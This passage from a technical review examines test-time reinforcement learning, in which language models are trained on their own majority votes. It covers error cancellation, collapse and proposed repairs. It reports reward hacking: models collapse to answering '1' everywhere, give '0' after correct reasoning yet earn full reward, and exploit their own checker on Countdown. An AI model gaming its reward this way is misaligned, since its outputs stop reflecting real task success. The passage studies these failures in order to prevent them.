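The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile with the model's test scores. Its degraded questions lost 63 points each on average, which should have lowered its MATH-500 average by about 34 points, and almost none of its questions were in a category that could offset this. Yet its reported pass@1 rose by 8.2 points. Similarly, degradation should have lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by about 8 points, but it rose by 3.8. The test scores may come from an earlier checkpoint than the question counts. Until someone explains the difference, the share of degraded questions is weak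 evidence of how much damage TTRL had done when the reported scores were measured.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tests this more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test questions and comparing its maj@32 with the untrained model's. The paper describes the gains as "relatively limited", though noticeable, and larger on larger test sets. On AIME 2024, performance soon levelled off, and by the end the model's samples all gave the same answer on nearly every question, which left nothing more to learn. This fits the sharpening account much better than the 18.8-point rise on MATH-500 does, even though both results come from the same starting model.

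### How other questions can correct a wrong vote

Wilson and colleagues' account of how errors cancel across a batch suggests how a model could avoid the theorem's conclusion. The model can still improve on a question whose majority answer is wrong if training on the other questions moves the shared parameters in a useful direction.

To test this, they measured the cosine between an update based on votes and one based on true answers. The cosine is 1 when two updates have the same direction, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Even two updates based on true answers differ if they use different questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine between true-answer updates from two separate halves of the questions was 0.842. Replacing the true answers with votes in one half lowered the cosine only to 0.834.

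The choice of questions lowers both figures. To correct for this, Wilson and colleagues also compared vote-based updates from the two halves, which had a cosine of 0.831. The corrected value is

0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 1.00.

The values for five Qwen and Llama models were between 0.997 and 1.013, all within error of 1. (Values above 1 come from sampling error.) So, averaged over enough questions, votes and true answers pushed these untrained models in the same direction. On single questions, the cosine averaged only 0.5 to 0.6.

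The difference comes from how contributions add up. If each question contributes an error of length 1 and the errors point in unrelated directions, 256 of them have a combined length of about √256, or 16. The contributions from true answers partly share a direction. On questions where Qwen3-4B-Base had a correct majority, their average cosine with one another was 0.022, so the shared part is about 15% as long as each contribution. Over 256 questions, the shared parts add up to about 38. The two totals are equal at 1/0.022, or about 45 questions, and beyond that the total from the shared parts is larger.

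The argument depends on the errors being unrelated, which is why flipping true rewards at random does much less harm than flipping them by a shared rule. If each reward has a 30% chance of being flipped at random, correct responses earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones earn 0.3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, but correct responses still earn more, so the update gets weaker but keeps its direction. Under the shared rule, the rewards on every question pushed the model towards short responses. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true-answer update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

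| Rewards flipped | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting gave 7.5% of these responses the wrong reward and had a cosine of 0.997, so its mistakes behaved like the random flips. They would not behave this way if the model made the same kind of mistake on many questions, such as misreading a common piece of notation. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where misconceptions are widespread.

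They then tested whether training also corrects wrong majority votes on questions outside the training set. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, using 256 questions per step, and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The starting model's majority vote was wrong on 66 of these. After training, the vote was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). Drawing new responses without further training would be expected to correct about 7%. Of the 68 votes that were right before training, 3 became wrong.

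The model had not voted on these problems during training, so the corrections must have come from training on other questions. This is good evidence that majority answers can change for the better, contrary to the theorem's assumption. It is less clear that the model got better at mathematics. In a parallel run that used true answers instead of votes, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. If the same happened with voting, more responses would have counted in the vote, and that alone could have changed some majorities.

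### How far past the vote

The size of the gain supports the sharpening account more than one might expect from the corrected majorities. The table shows the improvement in percentage points over the starting model on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Training labels | Single responses (maj@1) | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answers | +23.7 | +2.6 |
| True answers | +26.2 | +9.9 |

Training on the majority vote produced about 90% of the single-response gain that training on true answers did, but only about a quarter of the maj@64 gain (about 13 more correct answers out of 500, compared with 49). The model mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more often. On the 134 hardest problems, single-response accuracy rose from 18.5% to 37.4%, still well below the starting vote's 50.3%. The vote itself improved, but single responses did not overtake the original vote, unlike in TTRL's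 results.

Similar updates at each step evidently do not produce equally good models. Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch to 512 questions in a shorter comparison and the gap in maj@64 remained, so larger batches do not seem to close it. They also found that the vote's errors accumulated slightly faster over nine steps than unrelated errors would. Their training results come from short runs on one Qwen model, with two runs for each kind of label.

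Unlike this experiment, TTRL as Zuo and colleagues ran it trains on the test questions themselves, and for many more passes. This gives single responses more time to catch up with the vote, but it also gives the model more time to learn wrong labels. Batch size also matters. Lin and colleagues trained on only eight questions at a time. At that size, Wilson and colleagues estimate that a question's own rewards cause 3% to 10% of the change in its output for two Qwen3 models, and 30% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Lin and colleagues also counted by far the most degraded questions for Llama. Errors can still cancel across successive batches, but each question has much more influence over its own answers than it would in a batch of 256.

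MATH-500 has enough varied questions that training on those with correct majority answers can help the model on those with wrong ones, so a real rise in maj@64 is plausible. But a rise of 18.8 points is much larger than the 2.6 points Wilson and colleagues measured, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's trouble with its chat template probably accounts for part of the difference.

AIME 2024 is less favourable because it has only 30 questions, fewer than the roughly 37 to 50 needed for cancellation (66 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct). Errors can also build up when a question keeps the same wrong majority over 80 passes. On this benchmark, TTRL should mostly raise the accuracy of single responses to that of the starting vote, which is close to what it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

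## When training on agreement collapses, and attempts to prevent it

TTRL rewards a response for agreeing with the other responses to the same question. If a model answers "1" to every question, 1 wins every vote and all 64 responses to each question earn the full reward, just as they would if the model solved every problem correctly.

TTRL always rewards a constant answer, whereas ground-truth training would reward it only on the few questions where it is correct. GRPO then can't move the model away from that answer, because unanimous responses all have an advantage of zero. The "lucky hits" also disappear, because wrong answers no longer differ from one another. Reward accuracy falls to the share of questions whose correct answer is 1.

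### Collapse in long runs

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports this outcome on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems drawn mostly from a website for competition training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 questions per step and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At first, test accuracy rose about as fast as it did with ground-truth training. It peaked at about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while accuracy with ground-truth training kept rising. A full pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began when the model had trained on only about half of the questions.

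Agreement among the responses jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text and a final answer of 1.

Accuracy still peaked at about twice its starting value and 75% of what ground-truth training eventually reached. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test, so a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, was enough to show when to stop training, although TTRL is meant for situations where no such sample exists.

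Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, describe a less complete breakdown, in which the model could still do the science but its final answers no longer depended on its reasoning. They used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions. It improved for a while and collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to make a solution of a given concentration. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward.

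Better settings delay collapse but have not reliably prevented it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with different temperatures, batch sizes, numbers of responses and penalties for moving away from the starting model. Nearly all settings eventually degraded. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Some other label-free rewards failed sooner. Rewarding a response for its overall probability led to very short responses, and rewarding confidence in each word led to repetitive text.

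Whether and when training collapses depends heavily on the starting model. On DAPO, the rewards of Llama-3.1-8B had failed by step 40, and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B were almost all wrong by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's worked reasoning, kept a reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ground-truth training. The paper therefore proposes the collapse step as a low-compute way to choose a model for reinforcement learning, and says that it needs no true answers. But it defines collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy requires true answers.

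These results changed the Tsinghua group's conclusions. Zuo led both this project and the original TTRL work, with several of the same researchers. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues wrote of "unbounded lifelong learning". The 2026 paper concludes that rewards based on a model's own outputs "cannot scale indefinitely to create new capabilities", and recommends them mainly for small test sets. It also calls collapse a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. Its evidence doesn't fully support this claim, because most of the tuning used one small model and the distilled model did not collapse. The constant-answer argument proves that collapse is always rewarded, but not that training must lead to it.

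### Why small test sets hold up better

The same paper trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on different-sized samples of DAPO. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so runs on smaller samples repeated each question many more times.

| Questions | Passes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapsed |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapsed |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapsed |
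| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapsed |

The researchers repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds. The runs with 32 questions never collapsed, and those with 512 always did.

Their explanation is that a model trained on a small set of questions memorises the answers without changing how it approaches other questions. In support, they found that after 600 steps, the model's outputs on the training questions had moved about twice as far from the starting model's with 512 questions as with 32.

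*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* offers a simpler explanation. On a small set, the model soon gives one consistent answer to each question, so all the advantages become zero and training effectively stops. The distance measurements fit this account too, since a model that receives no more updates stops changing. The paper adds that large sets cause collapse by constantly supplying new questions. That cannot fully explain collapse, because 512 questions repeated 37 times also led to it, as did about 30 passes through the 1,024 science questions that Rahman and colleagues used.

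A stable run can still produce wrong answers. In the experiment on 32 questions whose majority answers were wrong, the model improved on other benchmarks but gave wrong answers to the 32 questions more and more consistently. The run was stable only in the sense that the model kept its general ability, but a TTRL user would be testing the model on those same 32 questions.

AIME and AMC, with 30 and 83 questions, fall within the range of sizes at which training stayed stable. MATH-500 is close to the size at which training always collapsed, but its problems are easier than DAPO's, and Zuo and colleagues trained on it for only 10 passes, so they may have stopped early enough to avoid collapse.

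TTRL can also collapse on a small set of questions. Wang and colleagues ran it on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 0.8% and 0.3%. Both runs collapsed, as did every other method they tried with these two models on that exam. When a model almost never finds the right answer, the vote has few correct answers to select from. On a larger set, the 1,351 mathematics questions of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%, which is close to guessing among ten options, but raised the stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.4% to 76.1%.

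Difficulty also matters on large datasets. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, training on only the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse for three passes. These questions can be selected without labels by choosing those with the largest majorities. Test accuracy came close to that of training on all of DAPO with ground-truth labels. Agreement soon settled at around 90%, which left little to learn, and the researchers warn that longer training could still cause collapse. The approach suits general training better than TTRL, whose users need answers to the hard questions too.

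Wilson and colleagues' work on cancelling errors suggests why hard questions can lead to collapse. If a model gives the same wrong number whenever a problem is too hard, the updates from those problems add up instead of cancelling. This is a conjecture, since neither group measured the updates during a collapse.

### How failure can hide in a stable run

The model can get worse on individual questions while its average score holds steady or rises, because it becomes more consistent on questions it could already solve. Lin and colleagues describe a "Correct-Answer Extinction Window", an early period in which the correct answer still competes in the vote before it disappears.

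They track this period with the flip rate, which is how often a question's majority answer changes from one step to the next. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of responses (about 26 in a vote of 64) while the flip rate was high, and only 3.3% (about 2) after it had fallen.

GRPO makes it difficult to recover from a wrong majority. If 60 of 64 responses agree on a wrong answer, each of the other 4 has an advantage of −√(60/4), or −3.87. If one of those 4 is correct, GRPO pushes it down much harder than it would in an evenly divided vote, where its advantage would be −1. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy on a question rarely recovered once it had declined.

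They also followed the questions that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing much worse on. The correct answer won the vote on these questions in about 58% of early steps, and almost never in the last third of training. Part of this decline comes from selection, since they left out questions that ended well. The flip rate is also an imperfect warning sign, because it falls whenever the vote settles, even if it settles on the correct answer.

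### Repairs that rely on the votes

One way to try to prevent collapse is to label every question once, by the starting model's majority vote, and keep those labels fixed throughout training. A model that gives the same answer to every question is then rewarded only where that answer matches the fixed label. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that on DAPO, fixed labels performed as well as labels updated during training and made training much more stable.

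This is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that fixed labels supply less of the correct update. The finding comes from single updates early in training, and weaker updates can still reach a similar score over hundreds of steps. Renewed labels seem to be better for short runs and fixed labels safer for long ones.

TTRL-Guard, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, keeps renewed labels but stops treating every majority as equally reliable. Its main component gives each question a weight of

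1 − λF,

where F is the share of recent steps in which the majority answer changed and λ sets the strength of the correction. If the answer changed in 4 of the last 10 steps and λ is 0.5, the weight is 0.8. The weight has to apply to the question's whole contribution to the update, as it does in the method's final formula. If it applied only to the rewards, GRPO would cancel it when dividing by their standard deviation.

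This weakens training while the vote is unsettled, but full weight returns once a wrong answer dominates the vote. (The paper's abstract describes the reverse, with weights shrinking as the flip rate declines.) Two other components are meant to help. While the vote is unsettled, the method gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Later, it randomly skips some updates on questions that were once contested and now have a large majority. Because the method has no way to check whether that majority is right, it also skips updates on correct answers.

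With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TTRL-Guard averaged 45.5% over four benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for TTRL. Most of the gain came from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a difference of two to three questions. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when a model starts at about 30% to 70% accuracy, and that its settings may need tuning for each dataset. This tuning is hard to do without true answers.

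Wang and colleagues make training more cautious when the votes are split. Their method uses Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred response gives the answer chosen as the label. When that answer has a small share of the votes, the method concentrates on pairs in which the model already ranks the preferred response higher, which tends to make the update smaller. The method also stores the responses to a question when they first become unanimous. If a different answer later wins the vote, the model trains on the stored responses instead.

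This method was best or equal in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It was strictly better in 18 and tied in 4, and in the other 2 every method collapsed. The clearest benefit was on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 39.5% to 45.3% instead of falling to 10.9%. Wang and colleagues report the score at the end of training, not the best score during it, so a late collapse would count against the method. However, they also changed the training algorithm, so the more cautious treatment of votes does not explain all of the difference.

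Other repairs weight votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning, or use unlikely answers as negative labels that the model learns to avoid.

Preparing the model before it trains on votes can also help. In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, only Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting without later collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B also improved after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and fine-tuning on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not work. The researchers kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so this approach still relies on labels, but at an earlier stage.

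### Checks from outside the vote

Vote-based repairs cannot detect a wrong answer that the model strongly favours, because the vote shares and flip rates for that answer can look just like those for a right one. Training on other questions may still happen to correct the mistake, but a method needs outside information to target it.

For mathematics, running code can provide some of that information. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn each response's reasoning into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the response's answer, that response gets extra votes. In the earlier example with 16 responses, the shared wrong answer had 3 votes and the correct answer had 2. If verified responses count double and only the correct ones pass, the correct answer wins 4 to 3. If the wrong ones pass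 too, the wrong answer wins 6 to 4. This could happen if the program repeats a mistake in how the response set up the problem, so code is better at catching faulty arithmetic than a misread question.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, checking by code raised the AIME 2024 score from TTRL's 15.8% to 20.8%, a gain of one and a half questions. On MATH-500, it added 2 points at the highest difficulty level but only 0.2 at the lowest.

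Three of the repairs can be compared on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each pair of numbers gives the scores, in percent, with plain TTRL and then with the repair, both from the same paper.

| Repair | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL-Guard (Lin and colleagues) | 13.3 → 19.5 | 31.3 → 36.8 | 52.1 → 57.3 |
| Caution with split votes (Wang and colleagues) | 13.3 → 16.7 | 29.9 → 34.6 | 57.4 → 58.4 |
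| Checking by code (Liao and colleagues) | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

Every repair beats its own baseline, but the baselines for MATH-500 differ by up to 9.5 points, more than any repair gained. The first two repaired scores are below the 61.6% that Zuo and colleagues reported for plain TTRL. Checking by code has the strongest theoretical case, but it gained an average of only 2.8 points over the three benchmarks, compared with 3.0 for caution with split votes and 5.6 for TTRL-Guard. The benchmarks are also small, so these results are weak evidence about whether the repairs would prevent the collapse seen on DAPO. There is more direct evidence that fixed labels and easier questions help prevent it.

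A model can also check its own work when checking is much easier than solving. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles and used each model's verdict on its own solutions as the reward. True accuracy kept rising, and both models did better than with a reward for confidence. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%. The researchers attribute the drop to the model exploiting its own checker.

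The comparison did not include majority voting, so it does not show that self-checking works better than TTRL. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, rising from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown also suits self-checking unusually well, because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. On a competition problem, a model that misreads the question while solving it may misread it again while checking.
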